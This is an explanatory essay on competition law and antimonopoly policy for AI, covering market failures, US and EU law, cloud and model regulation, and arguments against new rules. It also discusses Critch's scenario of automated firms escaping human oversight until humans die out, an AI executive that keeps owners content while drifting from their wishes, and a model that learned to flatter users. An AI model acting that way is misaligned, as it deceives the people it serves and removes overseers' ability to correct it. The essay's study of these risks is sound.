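# Antitrust and antimonopoly policy as a response to AI-driven market failure

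## Competition law, market failure and multipolar failure explained

Competition law, or antitrust in American usage, is the law against cartels, abuse of monopoly power and mergers that harm competition. Some people want governments to use it, along with other tools, to make artificial intelligence (AI) companies compete more. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that a few firms control the technology's foundations, harming customers, innovation and democracy. Others want the law relaxed so that the same companies can compete less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, warned that a commercial race to the bottom could worsen AI's dangers. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) recounts his request for an antitrust waiver so that rivals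 could discuss joint limits on their pace. Both groups are describing market failures, but of different kinds, and a remedy for one can worsen the other.

### Four ways a market fails

A market fails when free exchange leaves people worse off than they could have been. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024), whose economists must justify new rules in these terms, lists the usual causes as external costs, overuse of common resources, undersupply of public goods, market power, and poor or unevenly shared information. For AI, it helps to group these causes into four types.

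Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. A cloud company would be using market power if it doubled its price for AI computing, knowing that its customers had nowhere else to go. An external cost is harm to people outside a deal that the price does not reflect, as when a developer sells a model, a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's computers, and patients are harmed. An information failure occurs when buyers cannot tell what they are getting. For example, few companies that license a model can check the developer's safety claims. A coordination failure occurs when each party does what is best for itself, given what the others do, and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. This happens when two developers each skip a month of testing for fear that the other will. The EPA's list does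 not include coordination failure, but overfishing and damage to other shared resources are textbook cases of it.

Legislators designed competition law to address market power. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce US antitrust law, says the statutes aim to protect the process of competition for the benefit of consumers, so that firms have strong reasons to keep prices down and quality up. Other bodies of law deal with external costs (pollution rules, liability for accidents) and missing information (disclosure duties, product testing). Failed coordination is awkward to address because the obvious remedy is an agreement between the parties, and agreements between rivals are the first thing that competition authorities treat with suspicion.

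Even where competition law applies, more competition is not always better. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) makes the usual argument that firms competing for customers have to cut prices and invest in new products. It also cites research that found an inverted-U relationship, in which competition raises the rate of innovation up to a point and then lowers it. Thin margins leave firms less money for research, and quick imitation reduces the return on it.

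### Multipolar failure and the production web

Writers on the future of AI call a world "unipolar" if one actor dominates it and "multipolar" if many powerful actors share it. A multipolar failure is serious harm that many competing actors produce together, with no single actor intending or causing it. The best-known account is AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which contains several stories in which humanity dies out this way. The central one is the "production web".

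The scenario begins with competing technology companies selling "management assistant" software, which reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can leave nearly all their work to it. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind, so the rest hurry to do it. The most automated firms, in materials, construction, property and utilities, close deals faster with each other than with anyone else. Robotic manufacturers join them, until the group can run with no input from outside companies. Software and robots replace most of the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become plentiful and very cheap. The companies then stop using money that passes through human-run banks because the banks are too slow, which leaves government auditors without a paper trail.

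By now even the boards cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Nobody can bring an antitrust case against the companies, because courts measure harm by its effect on consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines do not need, dwindle until humans cannot survive.

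In Critch's second version of the story, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In a third, banks keep up by automating themselves and regulators demand fuller reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. All three versions end the same way. Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to play out whichever agents carry out which steps. A group walking to a restaurant is an everyday example. It is robust because the group still gets there if one walker is distracted, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who is in front. A robust process usually has a control loop that corrects deviations. In the production web, that loop is competitive pressure, which hurts any company that slows down. Critch sees AI companies' race to the bottom on safety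 as another instance of such a process.

Critch wants two kinds of remedy. The first is to give every company and every AI system a strong preference against harming people. The second is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and build ways for companies to cooperate, which is nearly the opposite of what competition authorities do.

The story is a thought experiment, and its weakest assumption is that firms always adopt the most efficient method available. A reviewer who otherwise admired the post pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt.

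A deeper objection came from the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano in the comments. ("Alignment" is the field's word for getting an AI system to do what its owner wants.) They argued that the systems in the story are simply misaligned. A company with properly aligned AI, as Christiano saw it, would automate and invest as hard as any other and would still pass the proceeds to its shareholders, who need air and water. If its automated chief executive saw a catastrophe coming, it would sit down with the board and explain. Nor need concern for humans cost much in the race. If everyone else saved 99% of their income and one party saved 95%, Christiano reckoned, that party's share of the world would have fallen by about half once the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is nearer a third, which helps the argument.)

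Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that boards would give some of it up themselves. At first, the automated chief executive checks in with its board. The meetings slow the company down and rivals drop theirs, so the board tells the system to carry on without meetings, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to strike a bargain to stop them, a point to which Critch added "see: antitrust law" in brackets. Critch's personal betting odds were at least 10% that such a race between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century, against at most 3% for a takeover of the world by a single power.

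Christiano was not persuaded. In his view, a system is plainly misaligned if it keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants. To a fair extent, then, the two were arguing about the meaning of "misalignment". The remaining question is how much speed a company gives up by keeping people in charge. If it gives up very little, better alignment methods would solve most of the problem without competition policy. If it gives up a lot, companies need a way to agree to keep people in charge, or a government to make them do so. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, thought governments would step in, since a few of them hold power over most of the AI industry and have strong reasons to prevent their own destruction. That is more reassuring about extinction than about lesser harms, which would give governments weaker reasons to act.

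### A race between two firms, in numbers

This can happen without automated chief executives. In an invented example, two developers, A and B, share a market worth $20 billion a year. Proper safety testing costs a firm $2 billion. If only one firm tests, the other releases its models sooner and takes $15 billion of the market. Each firm that cuts testing also raises the odds of an accident that would drive customers away from the whole industry, and this added risk costs A and B an expected $4 billion each. Each cell gives A's profit and then B's, in billions of dollars.

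| | B tests | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 8, 8 | −1, 11 |
| **A cuts testing** | 11, −1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A earns 8 by testing and 11 by cutting. If B cuts, A loses 1 by testing and earns 2 by cutting. A is therefore better off by 3 if it cuts, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both firms cut and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 8 each by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Formal models of AI races add more rivals, unequal leads and uncertainty to this structure.

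Several measures could prevent this outcome. The firms could sign a binding agreement to test. A government could impose a fine of more than $3 billion on any firm that cuts testing, which would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. Or the firms could merge. A single owner would test both firms' products, because the total would be $16 billion with both tested, $10 billion with one tested and $4 billion with neither. Competition law is an obstacle to the merger and perhaps to the agreement, but not to the fine.

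Whether the firms want a safety pact depends on the $4 billion that each firm's corner-cutting costs every firm. If an accident hurt only the public and cost the firms nothing, each would earn $8 billion if both tested and $10 billion if both cut corners, so they would agree to cut corners. The harm would be an external cost, and permission to cooperate would not prevent it. With the other figures unchanged, the two firms both want and need a safety pact only if each firm's corner-cutting costs every firm between $1 billion and $7 billion. Below that range they earn more if both cut corners, and above it each would test without a pact. The case for letting rivals coordinate therefore depends on the factual claim that AI companies would themselves lose heavily from the accidents they risk.

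### What the law forbids

US antitrust law rests on the Sherman Act (1890), the Clayton Act (1914) and the Federal Trade Commission Act (1914). Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would forbid two people to form a partnership. In the Standard Oil case of 1911, summarised in Justia's *Antitrust Law Cases Outline*, the Supreme Court held that the act prohibits only unreasonable restraints. Courts have since sorted agreements into two main groups.

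Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or rig bids, are illegal per se, which means that the court hears no defence or justification. The rule condemns even a price-fixing agreement that benefits consumers, as Glick, Lozada and Bush (2026) note in *The Consumer Welfare Standard and the Protect Competition Standard*. According to the FTC's guide, the criminal penalties are up to ten years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to $100 million for a company, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more.

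Most other agreements come under the rule of reason, whose steps the Supreme Court set out in a 2018 case about American Express. The plaintiff must first prove that the restraint substantially harms competition in a way that hurts consumers in the relevant market. The defendant may then show that the restraint also benefits competition. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. Some courts then weigh the harm against the benefit. Few cases get past the second step, according to Glick and colleagues. Which test applies therefore matters a great deal, and courts sometimes examine an agreement closely before deciding. For example, joint conduct that creates a new product can escape the per se rule.

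The European Union's equivalent is Article 101 of its main treaty, which bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its third paragraph exempts agreements that improve production or promote technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and real competition survives.

A firm acting alone falls under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolizing a market or attempting to. Being a monopoly is not itself an offence, and since the Alcoa case of 1945 a plaintiff has had to prove both monopoly power and conduct that shut rivals out. The European counterpart to section 2, Article 102, forbids the abuse of a dominant position. It is somewhat broader because it counts unfairly high prices as an abuse, while US law allows them if the firm won its position fairly.

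Merger control lets governments act on likely harm before it occurs. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and a 1976 law requires companies to notify the US government of large deals in advance. The EU's merger regulation prohibits deals that would significantly impede effective competition. In the United States, private parties can also sue, and can collect triple damages if they prove that an antitrust violation injured them.

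### The consumer welfare standard and its critics

Judges need some idea of what counts as harm to competition to apply phrases like "lessen competition". The leading test in the United States is the consumer welfare standard, which Robert Bork, later a federal judge, advanced in his 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox*. A year later the Supreme Court cited the book and called the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription", as American Action Forum's *Why the Consumer Welfare Standard Is the Backbone of Antitrust Policy* recounts.

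A simple example shows the economics behind the standard. Suppose that a product costs $2 to make and that demand is linear, with buyers taking 8 units at $2, 4 units at $6 and none at $10. Under competition the price falls to $2, and buyers pay $32 less in total than they would have been willing to pay. A monopolist maximizes profit by charging $6. Buyers' gain then drops to $8, the monopolist earns $16, and the remaining $8 is lost because 4 units that buyers value at more than their cost are never made. Economists call the buyers' gain consumer surplus and the lost $8 deadweight loss. Because this loss comes from the missing units, defenders of the standard focus on output. Hovenkamp (2021), a leading antitrust scholar, describes the goal as output "as large as possible consistent with sustainable competition", counting quality and innovation as well as quantity.

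Its critics on the left, the New Brandeis school, include Lina Khan and Tim Wu. They want courts to protect only the competitive process. Wu compares judges to referees, who call fouls without trying to calculate what the score should have been. On this view, Congress wanted antitrust law to disperse private power and protect small business as well as lower prices, so a court that excuses anticompetitive conduct because prices fell neglects most of the law's purposes. Hovenkamp sees a danger in the school's willingness to give up low prices and high output. He sees another on the right, in Bork's own version, which would let firms claim efficiencies they cannot prove.

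The two standards differ less in practice than the debate over them suggests. Glick and colleagues, two of whom have argued against any efficiency defence in merger cases, find that the standards overlap heavily and conclude that either can support strict or lax enforcement. The standards lead to different results when a practice both weakens rivalry and lowers prices. Under the 2010 federal merger guidelines, a merger that removed a competitor but lowered production costs could pass if the savings were likely to reach customers. Under the 2023 guidelines, the savings must also remove the risk of a substantial loss of competition.

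Changing the legal standard would not have stopped the production web. Critch blames the consumer welfare standard for leaving the courts helpless, but the companies in the story compete fiercely, so courts would also find no violation under a standard that prohibited only unfair conduct against rivals. The harm falls on people as inhabitants of the planet, not as customers, and neither standard is designed to count it.

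### Advance rules, antimonopoly policy and the AI supply chain

Apart from merger review, everything so far applies only after a firm has acted, when somebody sues and a court decides. Some governments have added rules that apply in advance. The main example is the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, which lets the European Commission designate the largest platform companies as "gatekeepers". The Act imposes a fixed list of duties on them, such as not favouring their own services in rankings, and nobody has to prove harm in each case. Its original list of covered services includes cloud computing and virtual assistants but does not name AI models.

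Rules of this kind belong to antimonopoly policy, which is broader than antitrust. Narechania and Sitaraman define antimonopoly tools as policies that address the economic, political and social drawbacks of monopolies and oligopolies. Antitrust is one such tool. Others come from the law of railways, telephones and power companies: a ban on owning businesses at two levels of an industry, a duty to serve all customers on equal terms, regulated prices, or a requirement that rival systems work together. Industrial policy, cooperative governance and public options (services the state provides alongside private ones) are also antimonopoly tools. Narechania and Sitaraman expect rules set in advance to work better for AI than lawsuits after the fact. Antimonopoly policy is also relevant to the race to the bottom, because a utility regulator can tell firms how to behave without having to decide whether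 they compete too little or too much.

The effect of any of these tools would depend on the part of the industry it targeted. Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI supply chain into four layers. From bottom to top, these are chips; cloud computing, which rents out the chips' power; models, together with the data that trains them and the channels that give outsiders access; and the applications people use. At the time of their paper, ChatGPT involved all four layers. The application used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made. Narechania and Sitaraman find the most concentration in chips and cloud, whereas the race that worries Amodei is among developers of the most capable models, one layer up. Some companies span several layers. Corrigan observes that Google runs its own cloud, trains its own models and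 controls many of the channels through which applications reach users, while Anthropic builds models and applications but gets most of its computing power from other companies, some of which also compete with it.

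## The case for breaking up and regulating concentrated AI firms

Advocates of breaking up or regulating AI companies usually start at the bottom of the supply chain. A handful of companies control the chips and data centres that other AI businesses need, and several of them also sell models and applications. A company that does both can decide how well its rivals' products work. Narechania and Sitaraman, law professors at Berkeley and Vanderbilt, have made this case at length. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, made an early version of it in *AI in the Public Interest* (2023). The competition scholars Stucke and Ezrachi reach much the same conclusions in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*.

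### Why the layers concentrate

Narechania and Sitaraman give a somewhat different reason for concentration in each layer. In chips, the reason is the cost and difficulty of the machinery. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest circuits, and each machine costs up to $200 million. When Narechania and Sitaraman wrote, only TSMC and Samsung could manufacture chips that fine. In cloud computing, few companies can afford the data centres, and customers rarely switch providers because their engineers know one system, their software depends on it, and the provider may charge an "egress fee" for taking data out. Some businesses have said that a 20% discount elsewhere would not persuade them to move.

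A developer spends most of the money for a model on data and training before the first sale, after which each answer costs relatively little. A model already in use may also collect fresh data from its users, which a newcomer lacks. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore expect only one or a few models to emerge in many fields. This is the most disputed step in the argument. Goldstein and Salib reject it in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). Amodei takes a middle view in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), saying that the need for computing tends to concentrate economic power but does not mean only one or a few companies will exist. Narechania and Sitaraman do not think that models anyone can download solve the problem, because those models still need the same chips and, at scale, the same clouds.

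Stucke and Ezrachi are more concerned with what happens to companies that build applications on someone else's model. They compare these companies to sharecroppers, since the data their customers generate can improve a model they do not own. The contracts they examined, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, also barred customers from using the service or its output to build competing models. Under these terms, a start-up could use AI to disrupt the insurance business but not the AI business. Stucke and Ezrachi expect the large companies to follow what they call a Venus flytrap strategy, staying open until others depend on them and then closing. They cite Google's Android as a precedent. Once it ran on about three quarters of the world's mobile devices, they write, Google made phone makers preload its apps and charged app developers 15 to 30%.

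### The harms they expect

High prices are the most familiar harm, and Narechania and Sitaraman cite cloud profit margins of around 30%. But they give more space to how an integrated company can harm businesses that depend on it, such as by favouring its own applications or copying a customer's product. Investors speak of a "kill zone" around large platforms, where they will not fund a start-up because the platform would probably crush it.

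Concentration is also a security risk. A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the supply of advanced chips, and one cloud failure can stop dozens of applications at once. If every hospital used the same diagnostic model, a flaw in its training would cause the same misdiagnoses everywhere. Concentration also causes political harm, partly because wealthy firms can pay for lobbying on taxes and labour law as well as on AI, and partly because the owners of a few widely used models would have influence over what people read.

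Much of this was inferred from railways, search engines and online shops. Narechania and Sitaraman conceded that ASML, for one, had not obviously abused its position. There is now some direct evidence. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali 2025) cites an FTC finding that one of the largest cloud companies gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve a big AI partner.

Narechania and Sitaraman also argue that biased or intrusive AI is partly a result of market structure. For example, if only one company has the patient data needed to train good cancer-detection software, hospitals cannot go elsewhere, and the company has little reason to spend money on accuracy. Knowing the market structure also helps regulators choose a target. If bad training data causes the bias, rules for the data supplier may do more good than rules for each application. Narechania and Sitaraman caution that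 competition may not cure these problems. It seems most likely to help when the flaw harms the buyer and the buyer can detect it. A hospital may well switch to a more accurate product, but a police force has less reason to replace a facial recognition system that misidentifies people, because those people are not the customer.

### Why they prefer rules to lawsuits

Narechania and Sitaraman want antitrust enforcement to continue but expect it to fall short. The Supreme Court has narrowed the claims a dependent customer or rival would bring. If a cloud company sells below cost to drive out a newcomer, the plaintiff must show that the company could later recover its losses. If the company charges a rival so much for computing that the rival cannot make money, the rival may have no case at all. Internet providers complained that AT&T had done this with wholesale broadband lines. The Court held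 that AT&T had no duty to sell them the lines and so did not have to put them on an equal footing. A plaintiff could also argue that large-scale computing is an "essential facility", which its owner must share on reasonable terms. But in *Trinko*, a 2004 case about Verizon's telephone network, the Court declined to adopt that doctrine and warned that forced sharing might discourage investment.

Lawsuits are also slow, and customers become more tied to the defendant while the case runs. Each suit covers only one company's conduct. Private firms can sue too, but they may be reluctant to if they depend on the defendant for chips or computing. A regulator could write one rule for a whole layer of the industry, employ people who understand the technology, and revise the rule when it stops working. This comparison assumes that the regulator is competent and independent, which Narechania and Sitaraman's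 own account of corporate lobbying gives reason to doubt.

### What each tool would do to a cloud company

A hypothetical company, Cumulus, rents out computing power and also sells an AI model. One of its cloud customers, Larch, sells a competing model. Larch takes in $130 million a year, pays Cumulus $100 million for computing and spends $10 million on everything else, leaving a profit of $20 million. The computing costs Cumulus $70 million to provide. Another cloud company would charge Larch the same $100 million, but switching would cost $60 million, which Larch does not have.

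If Cumulus raises its charge to $140 million, Larch closes, and Cumulus loses the $30 million a year it was making from Larch. But suppose customers who pay $90 million a year then move to Cumulus's own model, and serving them costs $50 million. Cumulus gains $40 million from them and ends up $10 million ahead. It might get the same result by giving Larch slower service instead of raising its charge.

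**Structural separation** would make Cumulus sell one of the two businesses. The separate cloud company would lose $30 million by driving Larch out and gain nothing. Precedents include the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railways from carrying goods in which they had a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman like the rule because it is easy to enforce, since a regulator only has to check whether a company owns the forbidden business. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* calls for the dominant technology companies to divest their cloud businesses. Ramzanali proposes putting computing infrastructure and development platforms in one company and AI models, AI applications and finished software in another, with no shared staff or directors.

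Ramzanali's rule exempts private data centres, which a company uses only for its own work. He accepts that a developer such as Meta could therefore stay integrated. The exemption may matter more than he allows, because Cumulus could comply by no longer renting computing to anyone and keeping it all for its own model. That would leave Larch worse off than it is now.

**Equal-terms duties** would let Cumulus keep both businesses but make it treat Larch as it treats its own model division. Ramzanali would also ban volume discounts, free credits and priority for favoured customers when chips are scarce, and he would make cloud companies disclose their pricing policies. Equal prices alone would not keep Larch open, because Cumulus could charge its own division $140 million too, and that money would never leave the company. Lawmakers have sometimes added price regulation to such duties, and they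 would need to do so here. Narechania and Sitaraman rate equal-terms duties below separation because a regulator has to keep watching the company's conduct, and customers may be afraid to complain.

**Interoperability** rules would make it cheaper for customers to leave a cloud company. Ramzanali would require cloud companies to transfer a customer's data without charge and to use open standards, so that customers can move their work between clouds. If that cut Larch's moving cost from $60 million to $5 million, Larch could switch and still earn $15 million in the first year. Cumulus would then lose a customer by raising its price, and would not remove a rival. But Larch would still need a safe provider to move to, and the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all have AI models of their own. For models, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest requiring federated learning,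 in which competitors train a shared model while each keeps its own data. That would reduce the advantage of the company with the most users.

**Merger and partnership control** addresses another way Cumulus could end the rivalry, by buying Larch. Von Thun, Radsch and Nie, in *AI and Market Concentration*, want authorities to use their existing merger powers on partnerships too. Ramzanali notes that the FTC found features of acquisitions, including revenue sharing and exclusive rights, in Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and in Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. Cumulus might also hire Larch's best people and license its technology instead of buying it. US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) complained to the antitrust agencies that this practice, "reverse acqui-hiring", looks like a way to evade scrutiny. Stopping such deals would keep Larch independent but would not lower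 its bill.

A **public option** would give Larch another supplier. If a government computing centre offered the same service for $80 million but moving there still cost $60 million, Larch could not afford to switch, so the public option would also need interoperability rules. If those rules cut the moving cost to $5 million, Cumulus could not charge much more than $80 million without losing Larch's business. Narechania and Sitaraman point to Japan's plan for a public supercomputer, and they warn that an American scheme for researchers could end up buying time from the same large clouds. The difficulty is scale, since Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon were expected to make $610 billion of capital investments in 2026, by a Bloomberg estimate cited in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). A public centre with a small fraction of that could serve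 universities and start-ups but probably not a developer at the frontier. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists a proposal that might be cheaper, in which Congress could convert stranded data centres into a public cloud if the investment boom ends in a crash.

Under **cooperative governance**, Larch and other customers would own the data centres. The margin on computing would come back to them, so they would have little reason to overcharge. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine a research cloud that universities, non-profits and government own together. A cooperative of commercial developers would find it harder to raise the money, and antitrust law would apply to it because it would be an agreement among rivals.

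### Neutral inference

Most of these proposals target the cloud. In 2026 several writers applied the equal-terms duty to models instead, because model developers had begun to compete with their own customers. Brookings gives the example of Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool used Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access in 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy the start-up. An Anthropic executive said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, but Anthropic was also building up its own coding tool.

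Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, think most discrimination will be harder to see than that. Inference is the running of a trained model to answer requests. A company that controls it can leave its list prices alone and give a rival application slower answers, more errors or later access to new features. Where an AI assistant chooses which outside service to use, its owner can also steer it towards a favoured one. Their remedy, "neutral inference", has three parts:

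- **Equal service quality.** The company may not serve its own applications materially better than similar outside customers, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk.
- **Open routing.** The company must keep records that an auditor can check, showing which services the model could have chosen, which it chose, and whether a commercial deal affected the choice.
- **Non-discriminatory terms.** Similar buyers must get access on similar terms, with a fast way to settle disputes.

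An auditor would send the same kinds of request through both channels and compare the results. Suppose that 95% of requests from the company's own assistant get an answer within 2 seconds, but for an outside customer in the same region and on the same service tier, it takes 2.4 seconds to answer 95% of requests, a gap of 20%. Besanson and Celani suggest flagging gaps above 15% that last through a seven-day window, unless the company has documented an objective reason. For example, its own application might run in the same building as the model.

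These duties would apply only to a company that has become a gatekeeper. Besanson and Celani look for three signs: many products depend on the model and would be costly to move, the model stays ahead of close substitutes on things customers pay for, and its owner has expanded into major applications that compete with those customers. They set no numerical thresholds, and it is doubtful that any company showed the second sign in early 2026. Brookings judged that a coding business cut off by one leading developer could switch to an equally capable model from another, or to a cheap Chinese one.

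Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes a broader rule with no such trigger. According to the summary in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*, the rule would cover any developer that offers outsiders access to its model, and would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Its exceptions for unlawful activity and security risks would need careful drafting, because a developer may have a good safety reason to refuse a customer but could also use that reason as a pretext for refusing a competitor. The regulator would have to distinguish genuine safety concerns from pretexts, perhaps within days.

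### What this offers against multipolar failure

Some antimonopoly proposals would help with multipolar failure, though the writers proposing them are mostly not thinking about it. In Critch's production web, people cannot stop the companies because they depend on them for basic needs. Rules that let customers switch providers, or give a government its own computing, work against that kind of dependence. A concentrated layer of the AI industry is also a convenient place to impose safety duties. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that governments could hold cloud or model providers liable for what their customers do. The Open Markets Institute wants a cloud regulator to conduct audits and stress tests, and Ramzanali would make cloud companies verify their customers' identities.

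This literature has much less to offer on the race among developers. Narechania and Sitaraman say they are not proposing a comprehensive approach to governing AI. None of the six tools would by itself make a developer test a model for longer, and Cumulus and Larch could compete on equal terms while both skipped their tests. Ramzanali would even remove a requirement to report the training of large models from a proposed federal rule on cloud customers. Civil society groups had objected that the requirement addressed no proven risk and would be hard to administer. But such reports would be useful to a government that wanted to know how fast developers were moving.

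The tools could speed up or slow down the AI race. Cheaper and fairer access to computing would let more developers in, and any agreement to slow down would need more of them to sign on. Separating cloud and model businesses might slow the race. Ramzanali observes that cloud profits help the largest companies finance what he calls an AI "arms race", and a model business without that income would have to raise money from outside investors.

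Stucke and Ezrachi come closest to addressing the problem. At the end of their article, they warn of "toxic competition", in which companies rush out flawed models and answer calls to slow down by pointing to rivals abroad. They want enforcers to consider the quality of competition as well as the amount. They do not explain how enforcers who open a market to newcomers would keep them from rushing out flawed models too.

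### Would rules freeze a young industry?

Critics say it is too early to break up or regulate AI firms. Barnett (2026) calls early intervention "precrime antitrust". Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) that at least five frontier laboratories were overtaking one another almost weekly. On this view, a rule that suits today's market may protect today's companies or block a better way of organising the industry.

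Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the structure of the industry changes slowly even though the technology changes quickly, because chip factories and data centres will stay expensive whatever the models can do. They also invoke the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little to act early on, and the industry is too powerful to regulate by the time they know enough. They would not separate chips from cloud computing for now, because joint design may bring real benefits. They also argue that rules need not slow innovation, since equal-access and separation rules for telecommunications helped internet applications to flourish. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman argues that long-term innovation depends on competition. He therefore rejects the view that America's largest AI companies should be left unregulated because of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose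 cheap model startled American companies in 2025.

The reply is convincing for chips and cloud computing, where the same few companies have led for years, but weaker for models. Brookings reports that three developers held almost 90% of the business market at the end of 2025, but also that OpenAI had lost its lead to Anthropic within about two years. A rule designed for the market leader in 2023 would have targeted the wrong company by 2025.

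Some remedies are also harder to reverse than others. A legislature can repeal a rule on data transfers, but it cannot easily put a divided company back together. Early action is therefore easier to defend when it requires portability and equal terms in the cloud than when it forces a split between models and applications. Reformers disagree about that split. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists a ban on model companies entering other AI markets as an option, while Brookings sees no sense in keeping them out of applications such as coding, where their skills benefit customers.

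## The case for leaving AI markets to existing antitrust law

Opponents of new competition rules for AI think existing antitrust law is enough. American law already prohibits cartels, harmful mergers and monopolists' exclusion of rivals, and courts could apply these prohibitions to AI companies case by case. Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, make the fullest economic argument for this view. Both work with the Center for AI Safety, so they take the technology's dangers seriously. Two research centres that are wary of regulation, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) and the Mercatus Center, add arguments about data and the harm mistaken enforcement can do. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, shares much of this view but worries about the industry's suppliers.

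### Cheap followers

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it at lower cost than two or more could. Goldstein and Salib argue that AI's training costs, though high, are too small relative to the market to make it a natural monopoly. They cite estimates that GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, that answering ChatGPT's users cost perhaps $5 billion, and that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was likely to exceed $13 billion. Revenue in a market of that size can cover training costs for more than one company.

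Their argument rests on three structural features of AI. The first is that a follower can nearly match the leader for far less money. They say capability grows as a power law of the computing used in training, so doubling capability takes several orders of magnitude more computing. An exponent of 0.1 would fit that description, since doubling capability would then take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the spending. If the leader spends $1 billion and scores 100, followers using the same methods at the same time would score as follows.

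| Spending on training | Capability |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100 |
| $500 million | 93 |
| $100 million | 79 |
| $10 million | 63 |

If capability rose in proportion to spending, the follower with $100 million would score only 10.

Followers also gain by waiting. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that better methods halve training costs every eight months. At that rate, after 16 months a follower could buy for $100 million the training that cost $400 million at the start, and its score would rise from 79 to 91.

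These numbers support a weaker claim than Goldstein and Salib's, which is that a model as good as the leader's is cheap to train six months later. At Epoch's rate, the cost would fall only from $1 billion to just under $600 million in six months, so a follower would have to wait longer or settle for a somewhat worse model. Goldstein and Salib's best example is DeepSeek's V3, which came out 21 months after GPT-4 and was far better. Its reported training cost was just over $5 million, about a twentieth of the more than $100 million reported for GPT-4. Epoch's rate would have cut the cost only to about a sixth in that time. Part of the gap may be that the $5 million leaves out DeepSeek's research. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million.

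A model that is nearly as good as the best one may not be good enough to compete with it. The scaling research that supporters of this case cite measured how well models predict text, and a small gap on that measure could be a large gap in usefulness. A company that uses AI to write software may pay a great deal for the model that makes fewer mistakes.

Still, the market has so far behaved much as they would expect. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which in 2017 looked like the obvious future monopolist because it had the money, the data centres and the newly invented design behind today's language models. In 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input for its o3 model, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. Goldstein and Salib add that models differ in style and strengths, so some customers will pay for two even if one is better on average.

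### Is data a barrier to entry?

The second feature concerns the feedback loop that Narechania and Sitaraman fear, in which the company with the most users collects the most data and so builds the best model. Goldstein and Salib think a change in training methods has largely broken this loop. Developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at hard problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics, and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. Engineers build the scarce inputs, which are good problems and realistic virtual environments for the model to practise in. User data can even make a model worse, as when OpenAI trained one too heavily on users' approval and it began to flatter them.

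They accept that user data could matter again for work that is hard to simulate. A model learning to be an electrician, for example, might need to watch a job by video and guide the person doing it. User data could also matter for much office work, where answers can't be checked automatically, and a company with millions of business customers would see more of that work than a newcomer.

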